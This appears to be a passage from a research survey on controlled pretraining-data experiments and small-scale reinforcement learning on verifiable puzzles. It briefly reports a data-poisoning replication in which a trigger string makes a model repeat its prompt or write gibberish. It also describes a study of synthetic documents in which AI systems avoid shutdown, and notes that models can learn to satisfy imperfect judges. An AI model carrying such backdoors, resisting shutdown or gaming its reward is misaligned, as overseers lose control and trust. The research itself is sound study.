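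Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers resumed training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters from early, middle and late checkpoints (about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens). They inserted some passages ten times in identical form, once every 100 steps, and others either ten times in different wordings or only once. They kept the rest of each batch the same so that they could trace any change to the insertion.

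Each time a passage appeared, the probability of the right phrase jumped and then slowly declined. It rose most for the copied sentences and least for those that combined several facts. The jumps were larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, but no larger at late checkpoints than at early ones. Chang and colleagues therefore suggest that more training data helps because it presents more facts often enough for the gains to add up, not because it makes a model better at absorbing a new fact.

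They also measured what share of the gain in log probability remained t steps after its peak, and fitted this formula:

share at t₂ − share at t₁ ≈ −a × log(t₂ / t₁)

The model forgets about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although the formula is logarithmic, with a larger a meaning faster forgetting. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a was smaller for reworded passages than for identical ones in seven of nine comparisons, equal in one, and larger in one. Identical passages produced bigger jumps, but the gains from both kinds were similar by the end of the experiment.

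If a fact reappears only after the model has lost the whole gain from its last appearance, the gains never accumulate. Chang and colleagues propose that this is why language models know so little about obscure subjects. The longest gap between appearances that still lets gains accumulate is less certain than the forgetting itself, because they estimate it by extending the fitted lines to zero. They also expect this gap to vary between kinds of fact.

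### Ten experiments in one run

Training a model from scratch for every question takes a lot of compute, so Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments in a single pretraining run. They argue that pretraining already covers many unrelated tasks, so researchers should be able to change the data for several of them without the changes affecting each other.

They retrained the smallest OLMo 2 model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens. The original OLMo 2 run served as the control, with the same initial weights and the same batches apart from the changes made for the experiments. Because its checkpoints are public, they only had to retrain the control's last 10,000 of 100,000 steps, so that its learning rate fell to zero as it did in the new run. The new run took 15 days on eight H100 processors, or about 2,900 processor-hours. It would cost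 around $5,800 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assumed for Olmo 3.

The ten experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data, but 2.6 billion of those tokens were ordinary text from the same source. Only about 0.55% of the data was text from elsewhere, text with unusual strings, or text with added noise. Two experiments, including one designed by another research group, have no reported results yet. The table shows the other eight.

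| Experiment | Change to the data | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional facts | Paraphrases of four texts, at an adjustable rate | 25% of questions about them right |
| Arithmetic reasoning | 500,000 synthetic word problems | 52% right on five-step problems (control: 6%) |
| Watermarks | Random noise added to the embeddings of some text | Detectable after training |
| Benchmark contamination (replication) | Test questions with answers, 4 to 144 times each | Scores inflated by 1 to 19 points |
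| Privacy markers (replication) | Unusual tokens added to dialogues | Rare tokens easiest to detect later |
| Verbatim completion (replication) | 1,000 memorised sequences removed | 74% still completed word for word |
| Poisoning (replication) | Examples of bad behaviour after a trigger string | The trigger makes the model repeat its prompt or write gibberish |
| Forgetting (replication) | Whole batches replaced | Loss on a batch drops after training on it, then largely recovers |

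Allen-Zhu and others had earlier trained small GPT-2 models only on synthetic arithmetic problems of the same kind as those in this run. Those models could solve problems with more steps than any in their training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk found a weaker version of this effect when the problems made up only 0.09% of the text. Their model, trained on problems of up to ten steps, got 7.2% of eleven-step problems right, compared with 4.6% for the control and 4.3% for guessing. A version with 179 million parameters did poorly even on the easiest problems, so the experiment would have failed in a smaller system.

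### Adjusting the dose

For the fictional facts, Bordt and Pawelczyk took four texts from Chang's collection and had GPT-4.1 nano write 10,000 paraphrases of each. They used a control program to adjust how many were inserted during training. Every 1,000 steps, the program measured the probability that the model gave to the answers to a set of questions and compared it with a target that rose linearly from 0 at the start of training to 0.08 at the end.

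If the probability was more than 5% below the target, the program doubled the number of paraphrases for the next 1,000 steps, and if it was more than 5% above, the program halved the number. To prevent sudden surges, the researchers later capped each change at 256 paraphrases, and then at 64. For example, the target at step 50,000 was 0.04. If the probability had been 0.03 with 500 paraphrases, the program would have increased the number to 1,000 without a cap, but only to 756 with the cap of 256.

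The program kept the probability fairly close to the target, with a lot of noise, and used 26 million tokens. That is about 6.5 million tokens per text, or 0.003% of the training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk treat this as a rough estimate of the exposure a model needs to learn the facts in one text. They warn that the rate varied during training and that the paraphrases may be less informative than natural text. The probability also ended at 0.05 instead of 0.08, and the model got three quarters of the questions wrong, so it had only partly learned the facts.

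### Do the experiments interfere with each other?

The five replications are partly a check on the method, because results that other teams had obtained separately might not reappear if the experiments interfered with each other. All five main findings did reappear, but Bordt and Pawelczyk aimed to reproduce the findings, not the exact numbers. In the verbatim experiment, for instance, their model completed 74% of the removed sequences, while the earlier study's model completed about 40%. Moderate interference could change the size of an effect without changing its direction.

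Ruling out interference completely would require training a model for every combination of experiments, or 1,024 runs for ten experiments, so they used short continuations from a checkpoint instead. Starting from OLMo 2 at step 100,000, they trained for 100 steps with about 1% of the data replaced by text from one experiment, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They did this for each experiment separately and once for all of them together. To judge which changes were larger than chance would produce, they compared them with the fluctuations over 2,000 steps of ordinary training.

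They first tried the test on benchmarks, where they expected interference. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They then tested the experiments themselves and found that no experiment's text significantly changed another's outcome. The results were similar at a later checkpoint and in OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

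This is good evidence against strong, immediate interference, but weaker evidence about effects that build up over 100,000 steps, since the test applies a high dose for only 100 steps. The test also can't cover the verbatim experiment, because the checkpoint has already trained on the sequences that the experiment removes. The finished models were very similar, with validation losses of 2.6100 and 2.6088 and accuracies of 55.15% and 55.51% on benchmark questions outside the experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk still advise against combining experiments that target similar behaviour or change a large part of the data.

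An effect measured in a small model may be larger or smaller in a bigger one. In the short continuations, the arithmetic problems raised accuracy on one-step problems by 45 points in the smallest model, 18 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8 in the 13-billion one. The larger models could already solve most of these problems, so they had less to gain. In the full runs, however, benchmark contamination had larger effects in larger models.

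Poisoning a larger model may not require more harmful text, since researchers report that a near-constant number of harmful documents can affect models of different sizes.

### Random numbers of copies

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built *Hubble*, a set of models for studying memorisation. The eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of text (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data. The standard models train on filtered web text, and the "perturbed" models train on the same text with insertions, including passages from books, biographies, chat logs and test questions.

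The researchers randomly assigned each example to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The examples with zero copies serve as a second control within the same model. If the model predicts a passage with 16 copies much better than similar passages with none, the passage's simplicity is unlikely to be the reason. The researchers also removed 7,540 web documents that matched the insertions, to keep the counts accurate. The copies totaled 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

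Perturbed models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the inserted text less than those trained on 100 billion, even though both had the same number of copies. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers can dilute sensitive text by using a larger corpus. Chang's results suggest that the model forgets more between copies because they are further apart in the longer run. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because a larger corpus both lowers the inserted text's share of the data and spaces the copies further apart.

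Six more models with 1 billion parameters received the insertions during only part of training. The final model had not memorised text that appeared only in the first quarter, but it memorised more when the text appeared only in the last quarter than when the copies were spread over the whole run. An experiment that adds documents to a late checkpoint may therefore greatly overstate the effect the same documents would have had early in pretraining.

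Wei and colleagues also checked whether the insertions interfered with each other by training three models from scratch, each with only one group of insertions (copyright, privacy or test questions). Each behaved like the model with all three groups. This test covers a full training run, unlike Bordt and Pawelczyk's short continuations, but it compares only three broad groups.

Inserted test questions often had narrow effects. A single copy raised the perturbed models' accuracy on some tests, but they rarely did better on other questions from the same test. On WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to, a model that had trained on a question in one format did worse when that question appeared in another format than it did on questions it had never trained on. A higher benchmark score after adding documents can therefore come from memorised answers, and researchers need to test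 the model on related questions that are not in the training data to tell whether it learned anything more general.

### Removing a construction

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues introduced filtered corpus training in 2024 to test whether language models need direct examples of a grammatical construction to learn it. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) explains that the method removes every sentence containing the construction from the training text, trains a new model on the rest and tests that model on the construction.

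One filter removes sentences whose subject is modified by a prepositional phrase, such as "the keys to the cabinet are here". The model has to choose "are" over "is" in such sentences without having trained on any. It can still learn from indirect evidence, such as simpler sentences in which "keys" goes with "are", or sentences with a different kind of phrase between the subject and its verb.

Filtering had little effect on grammatical judgements in either model the researchers tested. This supports the view that a network can learn a construction from related ones, which matters for the dispute about whether children need innate grammar. The conclusion depends on how thorough the filter was, since any sentence it missed would give the model direct evidence of the construction.

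The experiment also doesn't show which of the remaining sentences helped. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) studies this question using influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how much individual training examples contributed to a prediction.

### Removing a subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered dual-use biology out of the training data. This is knowledge that serves legitimate research but could also help someone build a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. The control had the same architecture and was trained on the same number of tokens, without filtering.

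O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to biological threats. The original questions were a poor test because always choosing the longest answer got 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. They saw no loss of ability outside biology.

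The removed knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models scored well below the unfiltered control throughout 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas other researchers had undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. This suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge rather than just failing to express it. They could still use such information when it was in the prompt, so the filter removed facts but not the ability to reason about them.

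### What filters miss and what they remove by accident

Bordt and Pawelczyk's verbatim experiment shows how hard it is to remove a text completely. They chose 1,000 sequences that the control model had memorised and removed every exact copy from the training data, but the new model still completed 74% of them word for word. Many came from software licences and other standard text. Near-copies with a different name or year presumably remained, and the model could reconstruct the missing version from them.

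Facts are harder to remove than exact strings because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Wei and colleagues trained models on biographies that were worded differently each time, and the models could still reveal the personal details. When there were many copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on these paraphrases recalled details from a name alone better than the model trained on identical copies. A filter that misses the paraphrases may leave most of the knowledge in place.

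A broader filter catches more of the dangerous documents but also deletes harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues first flagged every document with at least two terms from a list generated by a language model. Their strong filter removed everything flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the mid-training ones. A weaker version ran the flagged mid-training documents through a trained classifier and removed only 5.0% of all mid-training documents. The classifier labelled nearly half of what the strong filter removed from the mid-training data as acceptable. Any difference between the strongly filtered model and the control therefore reflects the loss of both dangerous biology and a lot of ordinary science.

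Researchers also have to replace the removed text, or the filtered model will train on less. Bordt and Pawelczyk had trillions of unused tokens from the same source and could substitute new ordinary text. In the weaker version of their filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed text with flagged documents that the classifier had approved, which kept the amount of science about the same. They also repeated a small part of the data so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the control. The comparison with the control therefore can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of filtering. A run that removed the same amount of randomly chosen text and repeated some of the rest would show how much the repetition matters.

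### Pretraining on text about AI

The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or harm people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model trained on such text becomes more likely to act that way when its prompt describes it as an AI assistant. The study compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The control started from O'Brien's unfiltered model.

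For one model, they filtered out most text about AI, along with negative descriptions of other intelligent non-human beings. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating documents from the rest. They trained two other models on the unfiltered text plus an extra 1% of synthetic documents about AI systems in difficult situations. In one model's documents, the AI systems choose the aligned action, which respects their developers' intentions, while in the other's they choose the misaligned action, for instance to avoid being shut down.

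The test has 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The synthetic documents cover the situations in 2,671 of them. The researchers kept the other 1,503 out of the documents to see whether the effect would spread to them. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option.

| Training data | Questions covered by the synthetic documents | Other questions |
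|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered (control) | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned examples have a large effect, which extends to questions the documents did not cover. The two models with added documents received about the same amount of synthetic text on the same situations, so the gap between 51% and 9% must come mostly from what the AI systems in the documents do.

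The evidence that bad examples make a model worse is much weaker. They raised the rate of misaligned choices by 6 points, to 51%, on the covered questions and not at all on the others. A model that guesses between two options will choose the misaligned one half the time, so the added text may have made the model guess without making it favor the misaligned option.

The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary text about AI has a harmful influence, because its rate fell on both sets of questions. But the filter removed fiction, news and technical writing together, so the result doesn't show which of them matters.

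Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same fine-tuning and preference training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with aligned examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time and the control 34%. The model with misaligned examples also chose it less often than the control, although it had chosen it more often before this training. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. Anyone who tested only the base models would have wrongly predicted that adding misaligned examples makes the final model more misaligned.

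Adding aligned examples only in mid-training, the last 10% of base-model training, achieved most of the benefit. This fits Hubble's finding that late text has more influence on the final model. Repeating the experiment also takes much less compute this way, because researchers can start several versions from the same pretrained checkpoint.

Synthetic documents can be far more uniform than anything on the web. Tice and colleagues used six language models to write about 2,800 documents of each kind for every covered question, in formats ranging from research papers to film summaries. Every document still presents a clear choice and explains why the AI made it, while natural writing about AI is rarely so consistent. The result shows that concentrated examples can change a model's answers, but 1% of more typical positive writing might do much less.

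O'Brien and colleagues had less success with synthetic text. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers with false information and added the results to the mid-training data, hoping to make dangerous knowledge even harder to recover. The false documents gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and further training on them often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the biology vocabulary in these documents helped the models guess the answers, even though the content was wrong. They also think that rewriting each document separately produced no coherent set of false beliefs.

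### One run per condition

Most of these designs have a single pretraining run for each version of the data. The error bars in Tice's results show variation across eight prompt formats, not across seeds. A fall from 45% to 9% is probably too large to be chance, but a rise from 45% to 51% may be chance. Using O'Brien's unfiltered model as a control in both studies saved a lot of compute, but if that run was unusual, it would distort the comparisons in both.

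Hubble partly avoids the problem by randomising within each run. With thousands of inserted texts, Wei and colleagues can measure precisely how the number of copies affects memorisation in a given model. Comparisons between models, such as those trained on 100 and 500 billion tokens, still rest on one run of each.

Repeating the larger experiments would be expensive. Each of Tice's runs took about 20,000 processor-hours, so running three seeds for each of the four versions would take about 240,000 hours, or about $480,000 at $2 an hour. Five repetitions of Bordt and Pawelczyk's run would take about 14,400 hours, less than one of Tice's runs, and would show how much the result of each of the ten experiments varies with the seed.

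## Reinforcement learning on small open models with checkable puzzles

The reinforcement-learning experiments that need the least compute combine a small open base model, a puzzle with a verifiable reward, and a policy-gradient method, which makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### Countdown

The most popular puzzle comes from the television game show Countdown. The player combines the given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The checking program reads this expression from the model's answer, confirms that it uses the given numbers and equals 32, and gives a reward of 1. If the rules require all four numbers, the program must also reject 25 + 3 + 4, which equals 32 but leaves out the 30.

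*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) uses Countdown because it has few possible moves but still demands planning and search. It also requires less mathematical knowledge than most mathematics problems, so if two models perform differently, that knowledge is less likely to be the reason.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular training method for such puzzles because it is simple and uses little memory. It judges each answer against other answers to the same problem:

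1. The model writes several answers to one problem, say eight.
2. The checking program gives each answer a reward r of 1 or 0.
3. The training program converts each reward into an advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards.
4. The update raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one.

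Suppose two of the eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to +2.65, so rare successes have more influence.

If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that puzzle. This happens often when a puzzle is too hard. A model that solves a puzzle 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 92% of groups. At a success rate of 50%, all eight answers agree in less than 1% of groups.

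The program usually makes several updates from the same batch of answers, and GRPO limits how far these can go. For each token, it divides the current probability by the probability when the model wrote the answer. This ratio, ρ, enters the quantity that training maximises:

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2, a token that started at a probability of 0.5 gets no further push upwards above 0.6 if it is in a correct answer, and no further push downwards below 0.4 if it is in a wrong one. Many versions also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point.

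### TinyZero

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a large model trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the method on a small scale, training base models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family on Countdown and multiplication problems. According to the project's description, the 3-billion-parameter model learned to check its own work and search for solutions, and anyone could repeat this for less than $30, which is less than 15 processor-hours at $2 an hour.

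The price covers only the last stage of training, since Alibaba had already paid for the pretraining. TinyZero alone can't show how much of the new behaviour came from the pretraining.

### Why Qwen learned and Llama didn't

Gandhi and colleagues used the TinyZero code to train two base models of about the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that trains a network to estimate the expected reward instead of comparing answers within a group. Both started with similarly low scores. After about 30 steps, Qwen began to write much longer answers and its accuracy rose. By step 250, it solved about 60% of the problems, while Llama solved about 30%.

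The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking a result, abandoning an approach that fails, setting an intermediate goal, and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did, and more often even than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, they first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to display chosen habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Fine-tuning on empty reasoning, or on placeholder tokens of the same length as the real solutions, left Llama at 30–35%, so longer answers alone did not help. Solutions that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, so Llama must have benefited from the habits rather than from seeing correct answers.

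The fine-tuning data all came from Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general text. They selected mathematical web pages that showed the habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. A control model, trained on the same amount of rewritten text with few signs of the habits, improved little. Because the larger Qwen model rewrote both sets, its writing style can't explain the difference.

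This is good evidence that the habits help, though it comes from one puzzle and mainly from one pair of models. It doesn't show that the habits are necessary, because other changes to Llama might have worked too. The researchers also couldn't find out where Qwen had learned the habits, because Alibaba has not published its pretraining data. Llama's improvement came from 8.3 million tokens of text, less than a millionth of a 10-trillion-token corpus. However, this text came right before reinforcement learning, when it probably had more influence than it would have had earlier.

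### Puzzle collections and smaller models

A model trained only on Countdown may learn tricks that work only there. Qwen, for instance, at first wrote comments such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high", but later just tried one expression after another until it found the answer.

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more variety, with over 100 programs that generate and check problems in areas such as algebra, logic, geometry and common games. Researchers can generate as many problems as they need and adjust the difficulty, which helps with GRPO because they can avoid problems on which all the answers agree. *RLVE* (2025) presents 400 such environments. Some involve tasks that ordinary software does far better, such as sorting a list, because the aim is to teach the model the reasoning behind the procedure.

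Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) applied PPO to even smaller models in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*. They trained five Pythia and SmolLM2 models with 70 to 410 million parameters on three collections of text. They used a separately trained reward model instead of a checkable puzzle. It learned to prefer original passages to damaged ones, such as passages with shuffled sentences or a continuation from another text.

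They found three technical faults that could ruin an experiment at this size. In some software, the parameters that were supposed to learn stayed frozen without warning, so training appeared to run but the model never changed. A researcher who missed this could easily conclude that small models don't respond to reinforcement learning. In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, rounding errors could push the probability ratio above one million. Extreme rewards could also drive a model to write nonsense.

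After fixing these faults, Haque and colleagues propose that success depends on a fluent starting model and an informative reward, not on the number of parameters. They suggest starting only from models with a perplexity below 20. By their figures, 8 of the 15 combinations of model and text met this condition, and the 70-million-parameter model never did, even on TinyStories. Size and fluency are hard to separate in this experiment because the larger models in each family were always more fluent. But fluency didn't depend on size alone, since SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters was more fluent than Pythia with 160 million on all three text collections.

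### Rewards unrelated to the answer

Qwen's head start on Countdown raises a larger problem. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a base model has already learned, a successful experiment may reflect the pretraining data more than the training method. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed how badly this can mislead researchers. It used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, on increasingly useless rewards in place of the correct one. The test was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, on which the model had scored 49.4% before training.

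| An answer earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| It matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A virtual coin lands on heads | 21.4 |
| It puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Anyone who had tried only one of these rewards on this model would have concluded that the reward worked. In other model families, the results were different. OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters improved significantly only with correct rewards, and spurious rewards generally had no effect on Llama or made it worse.

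When rewards are random, a good answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so without clipping, GRPO would on average push it in neither direction. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. If earlier updates have raised a token's probability above its upper limit, clipping blocks further pushes upwards but still allows pushes downwards, so on balance the probability falls back. Below the lower limit, clipping blocks only downward pushes, so on balance the probability rises. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token that starts at a probability of 0.85 and so has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore helps the token recover if its probability falls too far, but never pulls it back after a rise. As a result, random rewards tend to strengthen what the model already does most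 often.

One useful habit of this kind in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python code. The model did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Shao and colleagues also raised the model's score by 15 points without training by making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python." The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 22 points.

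But code doesn't explain all of the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only responses without Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared, but rewarding wrong answers still improved scores on MATH-500. They suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so rewarding them still reinforced reasoning that was mostly sound.

### Test questions in the pretraining data

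Wu and colleagues proposed the simpler explanation that Qwen had already seen the test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models completed the question word for word. For example, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of a MATH-500 question about powers of 2 after the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", and then solved it. The table shows the percentage of questions each model completed exactly.

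| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of shortened MATH-500 problems, many of which can't be solved from the words provided. On LiveMathBench, whose questions appeared after the model's release, it scored 2%. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's pretraining data, often with their solutions. A low score is weaker evidence that a test is uncontaminated, since a model can learn from a reworded question without being able to recite the original.

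To remove this advantage, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most small gains, which faded as the problems got longer. When they rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones, performance collapsed.

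They conclude that memorised test questions, not mathematical ability, explain the gains on MATH-500. The new problems don't fully separate the two explanations, because they differ from MATH-500 in other ways too. They are long calculations with answers such as 8586.00036544592 and need no insight into a word problem. Writing code may help a model organise a competition problem but do little for arithmetic that it still has to do without running the code. The correct reward also differed, giving partial credit for close answers because exact ones were too rare. An error of 0.5 in that example would still earn about 0.75.

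Newly written competition problems make a fairer comparison. On AIME 2024, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data was collected, weak and spurious rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. This supports Wu's explanation, but each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

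There is also evidence against pure memorisation. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by repeating stored answers. When they reworded the problems, it stopped using code. The model may have learned solution methods tied to familiar wording, as well as some complete answers.

### Replies and replications

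Wu and colleagues repeated the main experiment and again found that random and incorrect rewards improved the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also found that much of Qwen's gain came from an unfairly low starting score, measured with the chat template (the standard markers around a user's message). The base model scores much higher without the template, and reinforcement learning mostly brought it up to that level.

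Other results support this objection. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, almost as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat ordinary prompting before anyone credits it with improving reasoning.

Researchers disagree about whether random rewards work reliably. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report gains in Llama and QwQ models as well, and argue that contamination can't be the whole explanation. QwQ also comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, so only the Llama results extend the finding to another developer's models. Chen and colleagues calculate that clipping is too weak to teach the model anything directly. They argue that it makes the model's answers more predictable, which is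 not enough to improve them. They cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) applies the memorisation account to the network's internals and claims to identify the layers that switch Qwen from reasoning to recalling stored answers. But it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which could also happen because the model had improved.

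In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues present clipping as the explanation and state that large gains on Qwen need not reflect better abilities. They recommend testing new methods on several model families and using spurious rewards as a control. A run with random rewards shows how much a model improves without useful feedback. Generated puzzles are a further safeguard because the exact problems are unlikely to be in the pretraining data. The model may still have practised similar puzzles, but researchers can check this only if they know what it was pretrained on.

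### What the puzzles leave out

A Countdown attempt is a single piece of text with a reward at the end. Frontier developers also train models as agents, which use tools, read the results and decide what to do next, often many times in one task. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. This matters little in a short calculation, but in a long task one bad decision would get the same advantage as the hundreds of good ones around it. The framework Haque and colleagues released lets a model call tools, ask questions and work within a limited budget, but their own experiments had only one turn.

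Countdown's checker is also almost impossible to fool, so researchers can't use it to study how a model learns to satisfy an imperfect judge instead of doing the task well. That problem can arise in many useful tasks, such as writing a report, where no program can decide whether the result is right.

Finally, these experiments are short. Gandhi and colleagues trained for 250 steps, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300 in their main comparison. Shao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities instead of teaching new ones, but they limit this claim to the amounts of compute used in open research. A frontier developer who trains for much longer and on many more kinds of task might get a different result.

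## Reinforcement learning when the pretraining data are known

Because Qwen's pretraining data are not public, Gandhi and colleagues couldn't trace the habits that helped it learn Countdown to their source. Researchers who pretrain a model themselves can check what its data contained. They can also vary either pretraining or reinforcement learning while holding the other fixed.

Pretraining a model from scratch takes far more compute than starting from an open model. The three systems below therefore use models with at most about 1 billion parameters and restrict what the models learn, one to mathematics and code, one to generated word problems, and one to chess.

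### One attempt or many

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the argument depends on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, the base models match or beat the trained ones when k is large. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens reasoning that the base model already tends to produce. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue instead that models learn to combine old skills into new ones.

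If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose half the problems in a test are easy, and a model solves them 40% of the time, while the other half are hard, and it solves them 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the rate on easy problems to 90%. The table shows the average score if the rate on hard problems falls to zero or rises to 10%.

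| Attempts (k) | Before training | After, hard problems at 0% | After, hard problems at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 45% | 50% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% | 67% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% | 91% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% | 100% |

If the model stops solving the hard problems, pass@1 more than doubles while pass@128 falls by almost half. This is because pass@1 mostly measures how reliably the model solves easy problems, whereas pass@128 measures how many problems it can solve at all. GRPO can easily cause this, because at a success rate of 2% most groups of sampled answers contain no correct one to learn from. Updates on the easy problems may also make the model even less likely to try the approach that the hard ones need.

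If the success rate on hard problems rises fivefold, from 2% to 10%, pass@128 rises only from 96% to 100%. A flat score at large k is weak evidence against a new ability when the score was already near its maximum. A score near zero doesn't prove that an ability is missing either, because a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@128 of 1.3%.

### One format takes over

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on documents about mathematics, plus different mixtures of three collections of solved problems. Language models wrote the solutions, and each collection has a recognisable format.

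| Collection | Problems | Format of the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | A Python function that always has the same name |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python code between special tags |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Ordinary language |

They then applied reinforcement learning, mostly with PPO, on the GSM8K training questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They could tell from the format of each answer which collection the model was imitating.

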